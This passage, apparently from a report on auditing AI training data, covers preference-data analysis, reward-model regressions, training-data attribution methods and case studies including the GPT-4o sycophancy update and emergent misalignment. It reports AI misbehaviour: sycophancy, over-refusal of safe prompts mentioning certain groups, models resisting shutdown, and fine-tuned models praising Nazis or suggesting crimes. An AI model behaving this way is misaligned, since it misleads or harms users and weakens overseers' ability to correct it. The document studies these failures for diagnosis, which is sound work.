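In the hand-labelled sample, information seeking was the most common value, at 36.96%, and justice and rights was the least common, at 3.12%. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will do poorly in situations that call for empathy or democratic reasoning.

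That conclusion is shaky, because many of the labels seem to describe what a conversation is about. A question about where to get a flu vaccination is labeled "information seeking", and one about how to lose ten pounds quickly is labeled "well-being". In one conversation, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests calling them "Wombo". Obi and colleagues call this answer unethical but still label the conversation "civility and tolerance". A low share for justice may therefore mean only that few workers asked about rights.

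The agreement score shows only that five colleagues who had discussed the categories at length could apply them consistently. They could have done the same with categories for topics, so the score doesn't help here.

The classifier's results for HH-RLHF reveal a bigger problem:

| Value | Hand-labelled sample | Chosen entries | Rejected entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 31.82% |
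| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | 1.76% | 1.76% |

If workers had favoured answers that showed a particular value, that value should be more common in the chosen entries than in the rejected ones, but the shares are almost identical. Perhaps HH-RLHF favours none of these values, or the classifier may have missed the difference. It read at most 128 tokens, roughly 500 characters, while *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives the median length on the chosen side as 739 characters. The two entries in a pair are mostly the same text and differ in the final answer, so the classifier probably often stopped before reaching that answer.

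Even a perfect classifier of this kind would miss the therapy habit, because it would label both answers in all 2,000 comparisons about grief and loneliness "empathy" or "well-being", whichever answer won. Counts of these labels are better for finding gaps. For example, a company that wants to build a medical assistant could use them to learn that hardly any of its data involves patients' rights.

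### Comparing the winner with the loser

To find out which values the data favors, an auditor has to compare the chosen answers with the rejected ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) did this using 24 features, such as how assertive an answer is. GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair had more of each feature, and a statistical model estimated how much that feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen. The method can detect only preferences for features on the list. The effects of overlapping features are also hard to separate, so the paper warns that its estimates for two kinds of agreement with the user may be unreliable.

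In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use software to list the ways paired answers differ. The software converts each answer into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks complicated data into a few recurring parts, learns 32 features that describe these differences, about four of which apply to any one pair. GPT-5 looks at example pairs and describes each feature in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

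The preferences a dataset can measure are distinct from the ones its judges express, because judges can choose only between the answers they are given. An auditor can check which preferences those answers allow judges to express before the developer pays for any judgements.

In HH-RLHF, helping with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, which is what Anthropic would have wanted. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by the same amount, so a model might learn to sound confident when it is uncertain. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on anonymous models' answers, refusing a request reduced the chance of winning by 31 points. A developer that combined the two datasets would train on contradictory judgments about refusals.

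Movva and colleagues then reversed the verdicts on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes answered only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Training with 1,000 verdicts reversed raised the score to 46.2% without harming the model's other abilities. This is good evidence that the method had found the pairs responsible for the low score.

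The descriptions can still mislead. In Meta's Community Alignment data, answers that emphasised sustainability fared 34 points worse. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. An auditor who looked only at the regression could have wrongly concluded that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, though three-quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

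Many preferences also have little to do with values. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that educational content and clear, distinct sections counted most in favour of an HH-RLHF answer. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined the reasons people in the PRISM study gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the feedback explicitly mentioned agreement with the person's values. It would be rash to treat every preference as a moral judgement, though some of the other participants may have been influenced by their values without saying so.

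*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses a language model to estimate, for each of 66 values, the probability that a judge committed to that value would prefer answer A, prefer answer B, or have no preference. If two answers in a conversation about slavery are equally weak, the pair could count as neutral on justice, whereas Value Imprint would label both answers "justice".

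*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) describes a method that infers a short list of written principles, in effect a specification, from the comparisons. This list is easy to check against the developer's actual specification, but it may be incomplete. When Movva and colleagues tried the method, it missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals.

### Preferences that depend on the question

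Totals for a whole dataset can hide opposite preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF were refusals, which suggests that workers didn't care either way, but workers with strong and sensible views could also produce similar rates. For example, if refusals won 900 of 1,000 comparisons about dangerous requests and lost 900 of 1,000 about harmless ones, they would be equally common among chosen and rejected answers.

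*Anatomy of Post-Training* therefore also groups similar prompts and looks for preferences within each group. Its researchers predicted from Ai2's preference data how a Llama model would change, then trained the model to check. Their predictions about features of answers across the dataset had an R² of 0.9, where 1 would mean that they explained all the variation. For particular kinds of prompt, the R² was only 0.58. The researchers think this is partly because the groups were so small, often about 0.1% of the data, that training on them barely changed the model.

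### What the reward model learned

An auditor can also examine the reward model, since its scores are what steer the assistant. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, call their measure of this the "feature imprint". They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each HH-RLHF entry for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. They then fitted a regression to the reward model's scores:

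score = baseline for the prompt + b₁ × harmless + b₂ × helpful + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the entry has it and 0 if it doesn't, so b₁ is how many more points a harmless entry gets than a harmful one when everything else is equal. The baseline removes the effect of the topic, which was Value Imprint's weakness.

Revel and colleagues compared two versions of an open reward model, one before and one after training on HH-RLHF. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 2.09 points higher than another has an 89% chance of being preferred over the other. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the model still rewarded eloquence, but less than before.

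In 26% of pairs, the later model still scored the answer people had rejected higher. Some of those human choices may have been careless. Where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with it only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both versions agreed with it. (These figures exclude the many pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo found no difference.) But language models can make the same mistakes, and Revel and colleagues found that some feature labels changed when a different model did the labelling.

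For the invented assistant, the auditor could add "recommends a therapist" to the list of features. Therapy won 60% of the AI-judged comparisons about grief and loneliness, which implies a coefficient of about 0.4 on those prompts if the answers were otherwise equally good. A much larger coefficient would suggest that the reward model had amplified the judges' preference or had also learned it from other data.

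### What counted as harmless in HH-RLHF

Regressions can't show whether the winning answers were any good. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the 42,000 winning answers in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and sorted them into three groups:

| Winning answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
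| Unhelpful: misunderstands, repeats the question or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful: complies, or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

The harmful answers won because the alternatives were worse. Whether they do damage depends on how a developer uses them. A reward model learns only that they beat something worse, but a developer that uses the winning answers as demonstrations trains its model to imitate them. Chehbouni and colleagues first trained three small, older models to imitate the winning answers, then trained them on the pairs of winning and losing answers.

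After training on the full dataset, their GPT-2 model refused 61% of unsafe requests, compared with almost none after training on the helpfulness data alone. It also refused 34% of safe requests, and the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs. Some of these were apologies for not understanding the question, as might be expected given the many confused answers in its training data.

Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. The model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 30% of those with the word "young". Chehbouni and colleagues had noticed that words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, and "young" and "American" more often in the helpfulness data. They suspected that models were learning to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of danger. When they removed every prompt containing any of 50 such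 terms, refusals of safe requests fell in two of the three models and rose slightly in the third.

The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, with only one person per conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. Even so, "harmless" is plainly a bad label for many of these answers.

### Labels copied from somewhere else

More than 200 models had used HH-RLHF by the time of that audit, and most of their developers had no part in making the dataset. They inherit whatever documentation came with the data, though some of it may get lost. Bai and colleagues had described the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as a limitation of their dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cited this work, and about half described the conflict as a drawback of making models safe, as though it would arise with any data.

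Even simple facts about a dataset, such as its licence, get lost or altered when people copy them. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues investigated the licences of nearly 40 popular collections of fine-tuning data for *The Data Provenance Project* (2023), the first report from what became the Data Provenance Initiative. One collection, Super-Natural Instructions, listed the licence as "Unknown" for 513 of its 1,556 tasks. They also checked 84 randomly chosen datasets that had pages on Hugging Face, and 49% had the wrong licence label, usually one more permissive than the real licence.

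If half of all licence labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a developer that combines five datasets has about a 3% chance of getting all five licences right. These figures are from 2023, and some of the labels have probably improved since. But licences are easy to check, since their text is usually public, and a mistake can lead to a lawsuit. Inherited statements about who judged the answers are harder to check and carry less legal risk, so they are probably not much more reliable.

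An auditor should trace each inherited statement back to whoever first made it. If the original source is a Hugging Face page that anybody could have filled in, the auditor should report the statement as unverified. To find out which values the data contains, the auditor can read the comparisons themselves instead of relying on the label.

### How many comparisons to read

Reading all 100,000 comparisons at two minutes each would take one person well over a year of full-time work. The obvious shortcut is a random sample. If a fraction p of the data has some property, the chance that a sample of n rows contains none of it is:

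P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 100 of the invented comparisons, or 0.1%, reward answers that tell grieving users to stop taking their medication. A random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a sample of 3,000 would miss them about 5% of the time. But the larger sample would contain only three on average, and a tired reader could easily dismiss those as mistakes. China's 4,000-item check would almost certainly include at least one, but the dataset would still pass because the check permits a 4% failure rate.

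Random sampling is even worse at detecting a mild preference. Comparisons about grief and loneliness make up 2% of the rows, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20, and therapy would win about 12 of them. Coin tosses would produce 12 or more heads out of 20 about a quarter of the time. If the auditor instead searched for all 2,000 such comparisons and found that therapy had won 1,200, chance would not be a plausible explanation, because 2,000 coin tosses would almost always give between 930 and 1,070 heads.

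Targeted search works better when the auditor already has a specific suspicion and the relevant rows share a feature that software can detect. Users' complaints and the developer's specification are good sources of suspicions. The auditor might search for words such as "funeral", for rows from one AI judge, or for prompts similar in meaning to a known example. Searching by meaning helps find grieving users who write "the house has been so quiet since March" and never mention a death.

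A targeted search can't find a problem nobody suspects, and it doesn't show how common a problem is in the whole dataset. The auditor needs a random sample for both, preferably drawn from the list of examples in the order that training used them. Because the developer sampled the comparisons about grief and loneliness four times as often, 1,000 rows from that list would include about 75 of them, instead of the 20 expected from the unweighted dataset. Reading some of the rows that the targeted search rejected can also show what it missed.

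### Letting a language model read everything

Language models can read the whole dataset, which makes sampling less important. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), models summarise every chunk of the data, another model combines those summaries into one, and an auditing agent uses the result to judge how risky the data is. The agent can also inspect individual examples, which matters because 100 comparisons out of 100,000 could easily be lost in a summary of summaries.

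Having a model check every row against a specific question avoids that problem but creates false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 1% of ordinary rows, it will return about 1,000 of them along with the 100 comparisons about medication. A person could sort through those 1,100 rows in about a week, which is still much faster than reading everything.

Models also seem better than people at predicting what a dataset will teach. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers small datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would produce in a model. Some datasets produced several, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

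The model's lead over the people was partly due to luck. When it failed to name the behaviour a dataset was meant to produce, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which was a side effect of 67% of the datasets. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the people 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Three models acting as auditors all failed to name the intended behaviour for 20% of the full collection of 6,575 datasets. Ye and colleagues had deliberately searched for data with effects that are hard to foresee, so a typical dataset should be easier to audit. But their test was easier in other ways, because each dataset had only about 150 rows and the auditors chose from a list of eight behaviours. An auditor of the invented developer's 100,000 comparisons would not have a list that already included "recommends therapists too often".

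## Tracing a behaviour back to the data that caused it

An auditor who reads the invented developer's comparisons may find hundreds that reward advice to see a therapist. But the assistant could have picked up the habit elsewhere, such as from its demonstrations or pre-training text. To show that the comparisons are responsible, the auditor has to show that the assistant would recommend therapists less often if it had never trained on those comparisons. Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much particular examples contributed to a behaviour in this causal sense.

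### Retraining without the suspected data

The most direct test is to remove the data, train again and measure the behaviour. Suppose the assistant recommends a therapist in 70% of test conversations with bereaved users, and in 50% after the developer retrains without the AI judge's 40,000 comparisons. Training on less data can itself change a model, so the developer should also retrain without 40,000 comparisons chosen at random. If the rate is then 65%, only 15 points of the 20-point drop come from what was in the AI-judged data.

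Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the order of the examples and some of the starting weights are usually random. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each retraining test in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* 12 times, with four random starting points and three orderings of the data.

Testing each of the 100,000 comparisons separately would take 100,000 retraining runs, or 1.2 million with 12 repeats, so researchers usually remove groups of examples instead. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed, which was feasible only because each model had 67 million parameters.

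Removing examples one at a time can also give the wrong answer. If 300 comparisons all teach the assistant to recommend therapists, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, even if removing all 300 would end the habit.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics. The idea is to calculate how the trained model would change if one example counted very slightly more, and use that to estimate what would happen if the example were missing. The formula is:

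influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- **z** is the training example.
- **θ** is the trained model's weights.
- **f** is a number that measures the behaviour, such as how probable the model finds an answer that recommends a therapist.
- **L(z, θ)** is the model's loss on the example.
- **∇** is a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. (The ᵀ turns the first list on its side so that the multiplication works.)
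- **H** is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and **H⁻¹** is its inverse. Where the curve is steep, the other examples hold the weights firmly in place, so z has less influence.

If there are n training examples, removing z changes f by about −1/n times its influence.

Consider a toy reward model with a single weight, θ, which is the bonus it gives any answer that recommends a therapist. It learns from the 2,000 comparisons about grief and loneliness. Therapy won 1,200 of them, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives θ = ln(1,200/800) = 0.405. The influence of one therapy win on θ works out as follows:

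1. The quantity of interest is θ itself, so ∇f = 1.
2. The model gave therapy a 60% chance of winning, so the gradient of its loss on this comparison is −(1 − 0.6) = −0.4.
3. The curvature is H = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
4. The influence is −1 × (1/0.24) × (−0.4) = 1.67.

Removing the comparison should therefore change θ by −1.67/2,000, or −0.00083. Retraining gives ln(1,199/800) − ln(1,200/800), which is also −0.00083.

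The estimate is less accurate for large groups. If the developer removed 400 therapy wins, the formula would predict a fall of 0.33, but the true fall would be 0.405, because therapy would then have won half of the remaining comparisons. The formula assumes that 400 removals have 400 times the effect of one, which is only roughly true.

Restoring the 400 comparisons that the developer's filter deleted would also bring θ down to zero, since therapy would then have won 1,200 of 2,400 comparisons. An investigator who scores only the rows in the training file would miss this cause. Influence functions can estimate the effect of adding a row as well as removing one, but only if the developer has kept the deleted rows.

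Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining in a simple model that recognised handwritten digits. But the mathematics assumes that training has found the single best set of weights. Language models have no single best set, and developers usually stop training them before the loss stops falling.

### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 billion billion entries. EK-FAC approximates it by treating each layer of the network separately. It builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output, and then corrects the scale of the result.

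In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for pre-training text that had influenced an answer in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top result was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay.

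Grosse and colleagues didn't test this convincing-looking explanation by retraining the model without the scene. They warn that influence functions approximate the effect of a small, local adjustment to a finished model better than the effect of real retraining. They also searched only part of the pre-training text and did not cover fine-tuning.

TRAK reduces computation by compressing each example's gradient into a short list of random combinations of its entries. It also treats the model's output as a linear function of its weights. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that this assumption adds substantial error, but that TRAK can still distinguish very influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can make even this distinction unreliable.

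TracIn uses the checkpoints that a developer saves during training. At each one, it checks whether learning from a training example would also have improved the model's performance on a test example. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes data attribution for reinforcement learning, where the training data includes answers the model wrote itself, so a developer can score those answers only if it saved them.

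Researchers often test these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove many random subsets of the data, retrain the model each time, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

By this measure, the popular approximations can do very badly. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune the small Gemma 2B model. TRAK and EK-FAC predicted the resulting losses no better than chance, while the paper's own method, also called MAGIC, scored 0.97. On an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the existing methods about 0.25.

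MAGIC calculates the influence of training data exactly by working backwards through every step of training. It needs the original starting weights and the exact order of the data, which is another reason to keep a training manifest. Each question takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. But Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can handle a weighted combination of questions, such as the average over 100 conversations with bereaved users.

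MAGIC's predictions get worse when researchers remove larger shares of the data, such as 20%. Researchers also have to change some training procedures before MAGIC works with them. Ilyas and Engstrom tested how well it predicted losses, but not how well it predicted behaviours such as moralising or recommending a therapist.

### Results on post-training data

A method that finds the worst examples may be enough for an investigator, who doesn't need to predict the effect of every random subset. Paulo and colleagues tested this approach on a version of Olmo they had fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model gave harmful answers to 45% of their test questions, most of which had nothing to do with careers.

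Removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC rated most influential lowered the rate to about 40%. Removing the 20% it rated least influential raised the rate to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. The scores were therefore informative, but removing the most influential fifth of the data eliminated only about a ninth of the harmful answers.

Scores calculated on other models, such as Qwen and Llama, usually worked less well for Olmo, so investigators should be careful about using a cheaper model as a stand-in. Paulo and colleagues also couldn't work out why the most influential examples mattered. Those examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting data by these qualities worked less well than selecting it by influence score.

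Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* had more success with preference data. After training on preference comparisons, Ai2's OLMo 2 began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, provided the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Goodfire's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between refusing and complying. They looked for comparisons where the winning and losing answers differed in the same way.

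They found many comparisons in which an answer that complied with a harmful request had beaten a refusal. They changed the data in three ways and retrained the model each time:

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked comparisons out of 378,000 | 63% |
| Swap the winner and loser in top-ranked comparisons | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that generated it | 84% |

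Scoring the whole dataset this way cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that read every comparison. The last row of the table is especially useful for developers because it shows that the simplest fix worked best. That fix was possible only because the data recorded which model wrote each answer.

Rosser and Lee got much more discouraging results in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, using a quick version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning on about 25,000 demonstrations. They studied seven behaviours, including a liberal lean, bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% of examples that a method rated most responsible for it, then retrained. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing 10% at random.

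Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" alongside words such as "feelings", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. The researchers also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the model still used bold just as often.

The methods themselves were not useless. Rosser and Lee also tried them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, where they knew which data was to blame. Each method chose half of the mixture to remove:

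| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of risky advice removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparing internal activity before and after training | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| A classifier trained on internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |

Attribution seems to work well when a distinct part of the data causes a distinct behaviour. It may fail when the behaviour is part of a general chatbot manner that almost any fine-tuning brings out. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that this explains their other results. They used only about 1% of the original demonstrations, and their starting model often failed to act like an assistant, so some of the behaviours may just have been signs that the model had learned to act like a chatbot.

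Goodfire's success and Rosser and Lee's main exception both involved refusals. Recommending a therapist is arguably closer to telling people their feelings are valid than to refusing, so the hypothetical developer shouldn't count on removing the habit by deleting a few hundred comparisons.

### Matching text and predicted traits

Some tools link a model's output to its training data without testing what caused the output. Ai2's OLMoTrace highlights passages in an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. This is a good way to check whether the model has copied something. But if the assistant writes "consider speaking to a therapist", OLMoTrace might find that phrase on thousands of web pages, none of which had much effect on the answer. It would also miss a comparison that taught the same habit in different words.

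A topic can also appear often in the data without having a detectable effect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) examined the changes to an OLMo model's weights for signs of what the model had learned. Political content made up 1.74% to 3.74% of the fine-tuning data, but none of the changes the method found corresponded to politics.

Persona vectors help predict what data will teach. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. To score a training example, a developer compares the model's activity on the example's answer with its activity on the answer it would have written itself:

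score = v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer))

Here v is the persona vector and a is the model's average activity while processing an answer. A high score means the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would, so training on it will probably push the model towards the trait. The developer can calculate the score before training and remove high-scoring rows.

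*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score is a rough approximation of an influence function aimed at a trait instead of a particular answer. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. The score was less reliable when the training data looked very different from the behaviour, for example when mistakes in maths problems made a model "evil".

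A high persona score is a good reason for an investigator to look at a row and perhaps include it in a retraining test. It doesn't establish that the row changed the model, because the score would be the same if the developer had never trained on that row.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

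OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made sycophancy worse.

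OpenAI could reach this diagnosis within days because it knew which changes had gone into the update and which rewards it had used. It also still had the previous model, so it could undo the update without knowing exactly what had gone wrong.

The most important missing record was a measurement of sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for, although staff had discussed the risk. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

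OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The obvious next experiment was to retrain the full update without the thumbs-up reward, then without each of the other changes. OpenAI doesn't report doing this. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". The explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

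### The goblins

OpenAI's investigation of a sillier problem produced better evidence. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The increase didn't seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

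OpenAI then found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses.

The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained some of this. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by the creatures would have done so in roughly half.

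This still didn't explain why goblins turned up when users hadn't chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words through training and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The company concluded that the model had learned the habit under one personality and carried it over to the others.

OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers made the problem worse. Rewarded answers contained goblins, some of the model's answers became demonstrations for later training, and the next model learned to mention goblins more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's demonstrations found many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

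Each step depended on a different record:

| Question | Record OpenAI used |
|---|---|
| Who was seeing the goblins? | Responses labelled by personality |
| Which reward favoured them? | Answers from reinforcement learning and their scores |
| Did the habit spread beyond Nerdy? | Answers sampled during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions |
| Could it reach the next model? | A searchable set of demonstrations |

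The last step of the account is the weakest, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the demonstrations with goblins came from earlier models, or which models wrote them. A lineage record for each demonstration could have provided this information. OpenAI also doesn't report a training run that differed only in the Nerdy reward, so its evidence for the original cause is strong but circumstantial.

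OpenAI also found the cause too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had, despite never having a Nerdy option, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

### A procedure for investigators

For the therapy habit, an investigator could proceed like this:

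1. Reproduce the behaviour. Write a fixed set of conversations with bereaved and lonely users, collect several answers to each, and measure how often the assistant recommends a therapist. Repeat the test without the system prompt or any stored memories, in case they are responsible.
2. Find when it started. Run the same test on earlier versions and saved checkpoints. If the habit appears during reinforcement learning, check whether the reward model prefers therapy answers when everything else is equal.
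3. List everything that changed at that point, using the training manifest. Include filters, sampling weights, graders and contractors' instructions as well as new data.
4. Look for patterns by source. Compare how often therapy won under each judge, guideline version and answer-writing model, before and after each filter.
5. Score individual rows, including deleted ones, if the source isn't obvious. Choose the methods beforehand, because *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports the desired conclusion.
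6. Read the highest-scoring rows alongside a random sample. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that a row may score highly because of some other feature it shares with the behaviour, such as being about funerals.
7. Retrain with the suspected cause removed or corrected, and compare the result with a suitable control. Decide in advance how large a change would count, and run each version several times.
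8. Try adding the suspected data to a model that doesn't have the habit. Rosser and Lee did this with refusals, and the behaviour came back.

In the invented case, the fourth step would probably lead the investigator to the filter, since therapy's share of the wins rose from 50% (1,300 of 2,600) to 59% (1,300 of 2,200) when the filter ran. Deduplication then raised it to the 60% in the training file. To test this explanation, the developer would restore the 400 deleted comparisons. The developer should also lower the sampling weight on grief and loneliness from 4 to 3.33, so that these conversations keep the same share of training and only the balance of verdicts changes.

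Retraining the reward model takes little compute, so the developer could start there. But the assistant may keep recommending therapy even if the reward model no longer favours it, so the final test has to include reinforcement learning. Suppose five runs on the original data produce assistants that recommend a therapist 67% to 73% of the time, averaging 70%. Five runs with the deleted comparisons restored produce rates of 51% to 58%, averaging 55%. The filter then accounts for about 15 percentage points, and the developer still has to explain the other 55.

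## Why a complete record may not explain a behaviour

Even a complete record might not obviously explain the rest of the invented assistant's therapy habit. Models can learn things from data that a person reading it would not expect, and some of their leanings come from earlier training that the developer may know little about.

### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding demonstrations. In each one, a user asked for help with Python code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. The resulting model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

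A complete record would have disclosed the security holes in the 6,000 programming exercises. An auditor who saw them would have predicted that the model would write insecure code, and might have rejected the data for that reason alone. But the auditor would have found nothing in the exercises from which to predict the model's opinion about Nazis.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on a control dataset with the same insecure answers, but with requests that explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. "Demonstrations of insecure code" would describe both datasets, yet the control model did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant who gives a teacher the vulnerable code she asks for needn't have bad intentions, whereas one who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's program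 probably does.

The data doesn't have to involve code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got similar results at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Auditors are more likely to miss subtly wrong advice, which caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

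Training data can cause misaligned behaviour even when an auditor looking for harmful content would approve every row. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The trained model also gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

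However, many models trained on the same data do not become misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each one twice. Only two became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. They also point out that the original misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

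*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. So even an auditor who understands emergent misalignment well can't tell from a dataset whether a particular model will develop it.

### One added line

Tan and colleagues found that a single added line can change what a model learns from the same answers. They rewrote answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1, trained on these answers, also used Spanish and capitals when answering questions on other subjects. The researchers then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, without changing the answers. When they tested the new model without that instruction, it answered in English, often still in capitals.

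This technique is called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues think it works because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general. They suspect that the requests from teachers protected Betley's control model in the same way.

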